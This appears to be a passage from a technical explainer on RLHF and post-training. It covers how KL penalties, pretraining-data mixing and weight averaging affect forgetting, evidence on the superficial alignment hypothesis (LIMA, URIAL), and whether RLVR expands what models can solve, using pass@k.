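Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that retraining the reward model, so that training has k equal stages, would raise the gold score by β × d × ln k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 as before, a policy at 16 nats would score 1.23 with a single reward model and 4.00 with four in succession. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail when the stages become very short, because otherwise the gold score could rise without limit.

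## Does the KL penalty protect what the model learned in pretraining?

The KL penalty only partly protects pretrained abilities, and methods that target those abilities directly have worked better. When OpenAI trained a small InstructGPT model with 100 times the usual penalty, the model still scored below GPT-3 on two reading tests. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training brought both scores back to about GPT-3's level.

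The KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from the reference policy only on the prompts used in RLHF. If none of those prompts involves translating from French, the model could get much worse at it without any increase in the penalty. But the same weights produce all of the model's answers, so keeping the model close to the reference policy on some prompts may also keep it close on others, though only experiments can show how far this protection extends.

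### A stronger penalty or more pretraining text?

Ouyang and colleagues call their method of mixing in pretraining text PPO-ptx. It maximises

average of {r(x, y) − β × ln [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]} + γ × average of ln π(z),

where x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer and z is a piece of pretraining text. The part in curly brackets is the usual RLHF objective. The part with γ rewards the policy for giving real text a high probability, as pretraining does. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote.

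The pretraining term amounts to another KL penalty. The forward KL from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy equals a constant minus the average of ln π(z) over that text, so raising the average lowers the divergence. PPO-ptx therefore keeps the policy close to the SFT model on customers' prompts and close to the pretraining data on the kinds of text that data covers.

The researchers also tested whether the KL penalty alone could restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term, using GPT-3 itself as the reference policy, and tried values of β up to 2.0. The scores never fully recovered, and the learned reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, a γ of 20 or more restored both scores with a much smaller drop in reward.

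The penalty's failure is surprising because a strong enough penalty against GPT-3 should eventually turn the policy back into GPT-3, at least on the training prompts. The policy may have come close to GPT-3 on customers' requests without recovering GPT-3's performance on reading tests. Or, since the policy started from an SFT model, training may have ended before it got back to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data is critical, which fits the first explanation. Measuring the KL divergence on the reading tests would help show which explanation is right.

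Developers would not have wanted such a strong penalty anyway. Even with pretraining text mixed into the training, people rated the answers best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 2 or zero. A moderate penalty therefore improved the answers, but no penalty tested fully restored the reading scores.

For the largest model, pretraining text recovered most of what PPO alone had lost on tests with worked examples:

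| Test | Change from GPT-3 with PPO | Change from GPT-3 with PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | −17.8 | +0.2 |
| WSC (accuracy) | −14.4 | −1.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | −13.3 | −3.2 |
| QuAC (F1) | −9.4 | +1.6 |
| DROP (F1) | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | −3.2 | +2.9 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, the recovery was weaker. The largest model regained only about 2 points on DROP and remained 12 points behind GPT-3. Much of that gap probably comes from how the model writes its answers, since adding four examples to the prompt nearly closes it.

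The method also doubled the training time. With half as much pretraining text, the model often got worse at predicting such text as training went on. Early results suggested that people liked the answers better with four times the original amount, but training took several times as long.

Training on pretraining text during RLHF may also preserve things that developers want to remove. On TruthfulQA, with a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest model gave truthful and informative answers 75.2% of the time after PPO and 68.9% after PPO-ptx. For the smallest model, the rates were 52.4% after PPO and 28.5% after PPO-ptx. With two other prompts, the largest model scored higher after PPO-ptx on one and lower on the other. Web text repeats common misconceptions, so a model that keeps predicting it well may also keep repeating them.

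### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues compared the KL penalty with weight averaging. They trained a model using PPO with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities at the same reward.

Averaging sets each weight to

(1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF.

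If RLHF raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.40, an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.35. Changing α requires no further training, so a developer can try many values on a finished model.

A simple calculation suggests why averaging might work. Suppose the damage to old abilities grows with the square of the distance from the original weights, and the reward has levelled off by the end of RLHF. A model that is a fraction α of the way from the original weights to the RLHF weights then has α² of the damage and 2α − α² of the gain in reward. Halfway between, it has a quarter of the damage and three-quarters of the gain. This should hold only for small changes in the weights, which would explain why averaging failed for Harmon and colleagues when the weights had moved a long way.

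Lin and colleagues give a different explanation. Two models can rely on different clues for the same task. For example, one may recognise a dog by its shape and the other by its fur. An averaged model can use both clues, so it is less likely to fail when one is misleading. Lin and colleagues prove for a simplified classifier that averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar and the models use different clues.

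The early layers of a language model handle basic features, such as word meanings, that are necessary for both chatting and translating, so Lin and colleagues expected averaging to help most there. When they averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, the reward and the test scores both improved. The calculation above can't explain a higher reward, so this result supports their account, although RLHF may also have changed those layers too much.

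They then chose a separate α for the early, middle and late layers. With an average α of 0.2, this raised Zephyr-7B-β's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32%, and its scores on older abilities also rose. By their formula, the averaged model keeps only a fifth of the change that preference training made. It would be odd if a fifth of the change worked better than all of it, so the experiments may define α the other way round.

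Lin and colleagues also tried mixing pretraining text into RLHF, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data. This worked better than averaging for reading but worse for common sense and translation. OpenAI's results look similar: pretraining text fully restored scores on SQuADv2 and QuAC but left translation 3.2 points short. One possible reason is that the text Lin and colleagues mixed in was only about 0.03% of the original pretraining data, so it may have contained few examples of some skills.

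Many developers can't use the method because the pretraining data for the model they are tuning is secret. They can still use averaging, which requires only the two sets of weights.

### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

The KL penalty looks like a weak safeguard in these comparisons, but reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models new tasks by SFT or reinforcement learning and measured what the models forgot. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of one point for success and no KL penalty.

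With either method, some settings make a model learn more but also forget more, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could achieve. They measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a programming test.

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task while scores on tests of the model's existing skills stayed almost level. SFT reached similar accuracy only with much larger drops in those scores. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in those scores.

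Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measure that would predict forgetting under both methods. The KL divergence from the original model did so consistently, even though they measured it only on prompts from the new task. The size of the change in the weights was not a consistent predictor. In a small experiment with images, a curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, it explained 71%, and the researchers attribute the rest to noise in their measurements.

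*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends using the KL divergence to estimate forgetting without testing the old tasks. But the R² of 0.96 that it quotes comes from the image experiment. The relationship is weaker in language models, so a developer would still need to test the old tasks.

The image experiment also shows that the distance matters more than the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, then tested how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. The network could answer with any even digit for an even number, so many different sets of labels were fully correct. The researchers worked out which of these sets was closest to the network's original answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with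 reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close to the start

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, which researchers call on-policy training. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 45% of the time and by trial and error 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Out of 100 sampled answers, about 50 are correct. If the model learns to imitate only those, it will use algebra 90% of the time and trial and error 10%. Its KL divergence from the original is then

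0.9 × ln(0.90 / 0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.10 / 0.05) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

No other policy that always gets the problem right has a smaller divergence. But if the model learns from a textbook to solve every such problem by trial and error, the divergence rises to ln(1 / 0.05), or 3.00 nats. For a method that the model would use only once in a million attempts, it would be 13.8 nats. The model answers correctly every time in all three cases, but it moves much further from where it started when it copies an unfamiliar method.

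Real reinforcement learning algorithms do more than imitate correct answers, but Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, they also end up at the closest solution. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely, and Lai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy and offline methods, with and without learning from wrong answers. The on-policy methods retained more, including one that learned only from correct answers.

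### When reinforcement learning forgets anyway

Other results don't fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning seems to have caused most of the drop in the largest GPT-3's scores on tests with worked examples, while SFT did much less harm. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between reasoning models trained by the two methods. In Lin and colleagues' main experiment, the model learned from its own best answers and still got steadily worse at reading and translation.

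The type of reward may explain part of the disagreement. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If the reward only checks correctness, then once every answer in the group is correct, they all score the same and the prompt no longer changes the model. A learned reward almost always scores some answers above others, so training can keep moving the model further from where it started in small steps.

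This would make a KL penalty more useful with a learned reward than with a check. A good test would be to train one model with each kind of reward and compare the two at the same KL divergence.

Shenfeld and colleagues' findings also don't apply directly to the usual penalty. They measured the forward KL, averaged over the original model's answers, whereas RLHF penalises the reverse KL. And a measure that predicts forgetting when training doesn't control it may stop predicting forgetting once training pushes the measure down. The small InstructGPT's reading scores suggest this can happen.

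### Does the direction of the KL matter?

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model with just two behaviours, an old one and a new one. Let w be the share of its answers that show the old behaviour. If the two behaviours never produce the same answer, SFT on examples of the new one minimises

ln [1 / (1 − w)] + a term that doesn't depend on w.

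This is 0.69 at w = 0.5, 0.11 at w = 0.1 and zero at w = 0. The model does best by dropping the old behaviour entirely, even if it could reproduce that behaviour perfectly, because the training data contains no examples of it.

They model reinforcement learning as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to a target in which a share a of the answers show the old behaviour. Once the model can reproduce both behaviours, the loss is

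w × ln(w / a) + (1 − w) × ln [(1 − w) / (1 − a)],

which is smallest at w = a. With a target of 0.5, letting w fall to 0.1 would cost 0.37 nats.

Whether the model keeps its old behaviour depends more here on whether the training objective includes that behaviour than on the direction of the KL. The reinforcement learning target includes it by assumption, while the SFT data leaves it out, so the comparison doesn't show that the reverse KL prevents forgetting or that the forward KL causes it. The paper's own analysis shows that SFT keeps the old behaviour if the data includes old examples. If they make up 20% of the data, the best model shows the old behaviour 20% of the time. The need to include old behaviour in the objective also helps explain why pretraining text worked so well for InstructGPT.

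Old examples help reinforcement learning for a different reason. If 1% of a policy's answers show the old behaviour, a batch of 64 answers has a 53% chance of containing none that do. When that happens, the update is computed as if the old behaviour didn't exist. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that adding old examples, with suitable weights, prevents this without changing the best policy.

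They also studied how much the old behaviour itself changes during training. In their model, the change caused by reinforcement learning shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviours become more different. This is reassuring for skills as different as poetry and arithmetic. But their model has separate parameters for each behaviour, while a language model uses the same weights for both. The theory is therefore better at explaining how a model can stop using a behaviour than how training on one skill damages another.

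### Making a model robust to later training

Developers often tune a model again after RLHF, and this can erase what RLHF taught. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to prevent this in advance. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy that would still earn a high reward after any later change within a set KL divergence. For each prompt, this leads to maximising

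−λ × ln [average of exp(−r / λ)],

minus the usual KL penalty. A very large λ gives the ordinary average reward, while a small one gives more weight to the worst answers.

Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average reward, 0.9. With λ at 2, it scores 0.87, which is still above the consistent policy's 0.8. With λ at 0.2, it scores only 0.45, so the consistent policy ranks higher. Later training could make the second policy's bad answers more common, while the consistent policy has none.

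Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples. Both versions scored 73.0% on the MATH500 test before the fine-tuning. Afterwards, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the best FRPO version 64.5%, with nearly the same programming scores. They picked the best FRPO version from seven values of λ after seeing the results, which gave it an advantage, but all seven versions kept more of their math performance than the GRPO version did.

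They also trained models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or grade-school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the models trained with FRPO still refused more often than those trained with GRPO, and they learned about as much mathematics. GRPO's safety reward was slightly higher at small divergences, but it fell faster as the divergence grew. KL distance therefore can't be a complete measure of forgetting, since two models can move the same distance and forget different amounts.

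Weakening the KL penalty during the original training made FRPO's models more robust, because it left more room to find a policy whose reward would survive later changes. A strong penalty that protects what a model already learned could therefore make newly learned behaviour more fragile. But Sabbaghi and colleagues mainly tested whether models keep what they learned from reinforcement learning, rather than what they learned in pretraining.

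### Why some recipes leave the penalty out

Several recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty. DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, argues that the penalty only hinders a model learning to write long chains of thought, because that model has to move far from where it started, whereas RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far. The paper adds its other changes one at a time to show what each contributes, but doesn't do this for removing the penalty.

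Open-Reasoner-Zero, another recipe from 2025, did compare training with and without KL terms, and got better results without them. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model, and leaves one fewer setting to tune.

Both recipes use rewards based on checks, which removes one of the main reasons for a penalty. This fits what Ackermann and colleagues found with a rule-based check.

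Nvidia's ProRL, also from 2025, keeps the penalty. Its developers argue that the case for dropping it applies mostly to base models, which have to change a great deal before they reason well. ProRL starts from a model that already writes coherent chains of thought, so there is more to preserve. The penalty also helped keep the model's answers varied and its training stable over thousands of steps.

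During such a long run, the KL penalty can grow until it dominates the objective and the model almost stops learning. ProRL therefore periodically resets the reference model to a recent copy of the model being trained. This allows training to continue, but after several resets the penalty no longer limits how far the model can drift in total from the original, so it offers little direct protection for pretrained abilities.

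Researchers still disagreed in 2026. Sabbaghi and colleagues kept a KL penalty in their objective, while Wang and colleagues left it out.

Even without the penalty, other parts of training restrain the model. Clipping and small learning rates keep each update small, and on-policy training favours answers the model already gives. But none of these limits how far the model can move in total, and on-policy training is a weaker restraint in large runs that reuse older answers. Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty could keep training stable in such runs.

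The best evidence that these limits can protect older abilities comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained language models with 3 billion parameters on one narrow task each. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero trained models with 32 billion parameters, and they argue for dropping the penalty to help models learn to reason better. Higher scores in mathematics competitions don't measure whether a model has kept older abilities, such as translating French.

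## How much of a model's ability comes from pretraining?

Most of the knowledge behind a chatbot's answers probably comes from pretraining. In the experiments usually cited for this, researchers turned base models into passable assistants with 1,000 examples, or with a prompt and no further training. These experiments directly show only that a base model needs little or no further training to adopt an assistant's manner. They are weaker evidence about mathematics and programming, where models keep improving as developers add training data.

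### A small share of the compute

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run used only 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, and some of that compute went to training on pretraining text rather than learning from human feedback.

But pretraining's share of compute doesn't measure its share of a model's ability, because compute counts arithmetic operations regardless of how much they change the model. The drop in GPT-3's reading scores shows that even brief training can change a lot.

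Brief training can also add knowledge that pretraining can't have supplied. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended, then fine-tuned the model on a question and answer about each. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 65% on those questions, and from 12% to 37% on related questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023. The fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the pretraining compute, but it was supervised, so the result isn't evidence about RLHF.

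The InstructGPT figures are also old, and some developers now spend a much larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when talking to users. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model.

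"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They varied the prompts widely but kept the answers in one helpful style.

Crowdworkers then compared the model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal to or better than the other model's 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. GPT-4's answer was therefore strictly better 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples.

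Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in ten test chats from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are probably too few to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, which suggests it already had most of the ability it needed. In a separate test on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers.

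LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different pretraining, so LIMA's win doesn't show that RLHF is unnecessary. Teaching a model to refuse seems to take more than a handful of examples. LIMA's training data included 13 prompts with some harmful content, and the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

### Do more examples teach a model to reason?

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that LIMA's evaluation mostly rewarded style. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps, with up to 10,000 examples. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, with no sign of levelling off after the first thousand. (It must level off eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

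They also trained two copies of Llama-3 8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. A model can therefore win this sort of comparison while being bad at maths, and LIMA's main results came from similar comparisons.

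To see what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply within 100 examples and then leveled off, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

That seems right if the hypothesis means that a few examples are enough to get a model's best performance. But the later examples may have made the model use its existing reasoning more reliably, rather than teaching it new reasoning. In tests by Munjal and colleagues, a Llama 3 base model with only 3 billion parameters solved 74% of GSM8K problems when given 20 attempts at each. That is a big advantage over one attempt, but the result suggests that a model that scores low after light tuning can still have a lot of ability.

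### An assistant without any training

If tuning mostly changes style, a tuned model and its base model should agree on most words. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,000 prompts in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model such as Llama-2-chat write an answer, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

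The token the tuned model chose was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The models clearly disagreed at the other 8% or so. (The paper gives 5–7% for the three pairs of models it compared, which doesn't quite match.) Many of the disagreements were over words such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", which set the tone or introduce a warning or refusal. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first. The models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

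These percentages make the models look more alike than they are in use. The base model always continued text that the tuned model had begun, so it never had to find the right opening. Even so, in an answer of 200 tokens, it would have chosen a different token about 45 times. One early change, from "Sure" to "Sorry", can decide whether the user gets any help. The comparison also uses only how the models rank possible tokens, so it doesn't measure the overconfidence that RLHF can produce.

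The researchers therefore also tried to get base models to act as assistants by themselves. Their prompt, URIAL, has general instructions and three example questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT rated their safety. These are the averages:

| Model | Base, simple prompt | Base, URIAL | Tuned version |
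|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

The prompt changed no weights, so the base models must already have had whatever these answers required. Prompting could even make a base model cautious. With eight examples in the prompt instead of three, the smaller Llama's safety score rose to 4.97, compared with 5.00 for the version with RLHF.

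The URIAL prompt drew on earlier work with human feedback. The researchers modelled its answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4 because people liked their style, which tends to include a warm opening and a list of points. URIAL shows that a base model can produce what people want once somebody has learned what that is, and RLHF is one way to learn it.

The ratings also cover mostly open-ended questions. The open models were weak at programming and mathematics whether the researchers prompted them or other developers tuned them. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues accept that programming may still need tuning.

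### How many weights change

If RLHF only selects among existing abilities, it might also leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a category in which they include DPO and similar methods. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning.

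The share of weights that change in fine-tuning depends much more on whether the model trains on answers it was already likely to give than on the KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left about 7% unchanged. In a direct test of the KL penalty, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

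"Unchanged" here partly reflects how computers store the weights. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but most of the resulting changes are too small to alter the stored value. To do so, a change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is 0.000078, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction. The paper also cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the effect disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

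Rounding may not fully explain the pattern. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that low precision makes the pattern more visible without causing it, because reinforcement learning also tends to avoid the weights most closely tied to each layer's main directions. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with the apparently unchanged weights frozen, the new models matched or beat the originals on every test, so the changes lost in rounding can't have mattered much for those tests.

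The number of changed weights is still a poor measure of what a model has learned. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% is 350 million weights, which is more than enough to encode something new. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that more weights change as reinforcement learning continues, so the share depends on when training stops. Supervised fine-tuning changes most of the weights, even though training on a thousand examples seems to teach mainly a style.

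### How much information is in human feedback?

Another argument for the view is that rewards carry very little information. A comparison between two answers has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less if the result is predictable. If one answer has a 90% chance of winning, the average is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The same count gives an upper limit for InstructGPT. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 362,880 = 18.5 bits. Even if labellers had ranked nine answers for every one of the roughly 33,000 prompts, the rankings would hold about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. The reward model then scores many answers, but it learned the labellers' preferences from these rankings, so its scores add no further information about those preferences.

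Text carries far more information than rankings do. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 25%, seeing that token provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At that rate, LIMA's examples would hold about 190 kilobytes, and every 100 billion tokens of pretraining text would hold 25 gigabytes. The rankings from OpenAI's labellers held 76 kilobytes, which is too little to have taught GPT-3 French or organic chemistry.

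A few bits can still change a model's behaviour completely if they are used to choose between things it can already do. Suppose a base model can write like a million different kinds of author. Picking one of them, say a patient expert who answers the question, takes only log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, but it affects every answer the model gives.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines this idea formally. It measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The information a pretrained model holds about the task is how much shorter the program can be when it can use the model. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

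Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that work, made from prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong results on some tasks. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over 90,000 times as much.

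In the same experiments, base models could reach strong scores, but reaching their best scores typically took programs megabytes or even gigabytes long. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. Post-training therefore made it much easier to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible. This also helps reconcile LIMA with its critics, since a short program can get a good score from a base model, but a better score needs a much longer one.

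However, a program's length doesn't measure the work needed to find it. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits of information per game. So practice can build a skill from very sparse rewards, given enough attempts. The bit count is therefore a weak argument that reinforcement learning can't teach skills, although it is strong evidence that RLHF doesn't teach many facts.

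### What would count against the view

The selection view would be wrong about a task if the base model couldn't do it with any prompt or sampling budget, and RLHF alone made it possible. The SFT model would have to fail too, because otherwise the demonstrations might have taught the skill. None of the experiments above tested this. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed after RLHF, which is consistent with the selection view but doesn't rule out a new ability on some other task.

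A convincing test needs a task that guessing can't solve, such as writing a long program that must pass thorough checks. It also needs more than a large number of failed attempts. If a base model fails 10,000 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as 0.03%. Raising that to 50% requires a KL divergence of only

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.0003) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9997) = 3.4 nats,

so reinforcement learning could do it just by making a rare success common.

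The case would be much stronger if the base model's chance were nearer to one in 10³⁰, because the model would then have had to build up to a solution through intermediate steps. Sampling can't measure a chance that small, but researchers can calculate the probability the base model gives each of the tuned model's solutions. A long solution can be worded in many ways, so they would also need to check that the base model gives the key steps a tiny probability however it words them.

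## Can reinforcement learning add abilities that the base model lacks?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can add abilities, at least in small experiments where researchers control what the model learns beforehand. In those experiments, models learned to combine familiar steps into solutions they had almost never produced before, even in 1,024 attempts. On standard maths and programming tests, RLVR seems mostly to make models reliable at problems their base models already solved occasionally.

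RLVR is a stronger test than RLHF of the claim that abilities come from pretraining, because checks are harder to exploit than learned rewards and developers can therefore train against them for longer. If RLVR added nothing, RLHF would be unlikely to add much either. But evidence that RLVR adds abilities wouldn't show that RLHF does too, because practice against a check may teach a model skills that human preferences never would.

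### Counting many attempts

Researchers test whether a model can solve a problem at all by sampling k answers and counting the problem as solved if any answer is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems solved this way.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. Suppose RLVR then raises its chance per attempt to 90% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The tuned model's pass@1 is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, and its pass@256 is 60%.

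| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the tuned model at about 46 attempts. The tuned model is the better choice for a single answer, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems at all.

Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually sample a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

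pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 3 correct answers out of 10, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

### When the base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that real models behave much like the ones in this example. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B to versions of them that other developers had trained using RLVR. They also tested models on programming and on maths problems with pictures, but the starting models there had already had some post-training. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

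The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems at 128 attempts. DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Oat-Zero led by nearly 30 points at first on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

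The models also solved mostly the same problems. On that competition, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 problems and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RLVR model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

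| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point, or about 7 problems. Over the next 300 steps, the model improved by 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on new ones, and the number of new problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about another 36. Longer training on the same 2,000 problems seems to have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve without making it much better at maths.

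The loss did not always occur. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and pass@256 on new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. These results are good evidence that RLVR hardly expanded the set of problems the model could solve, but weak evidence that it shrinks that set.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left the model's pass@1 about the same but made its pass@128 much lower. Kirk and colleagues had similarly found that heavier penalties made summaries less varied, so in practice the penalty can't be relied on to preserve a model's rarer solutions.

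Yue and colleagues argue that every line of reasoning in the RLVR models was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is that the RLVR model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave them a high average probability per token. But they checked only two problems this way, and an average can hide a single decisive step that the base model would almost never take. In a 1,000-token answer, one token with a probability of one in a million would raise perplexity by only about 1.4%.

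Distillation, in which a small model learns by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts per problem. A model of this size can therefore hold more ability than pretraining gave it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) didn't add that ability, probably because the model learns only from answers it generates itself.

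### What does a success in 1,024 attempts mean?

One objection is that some of the base models' successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

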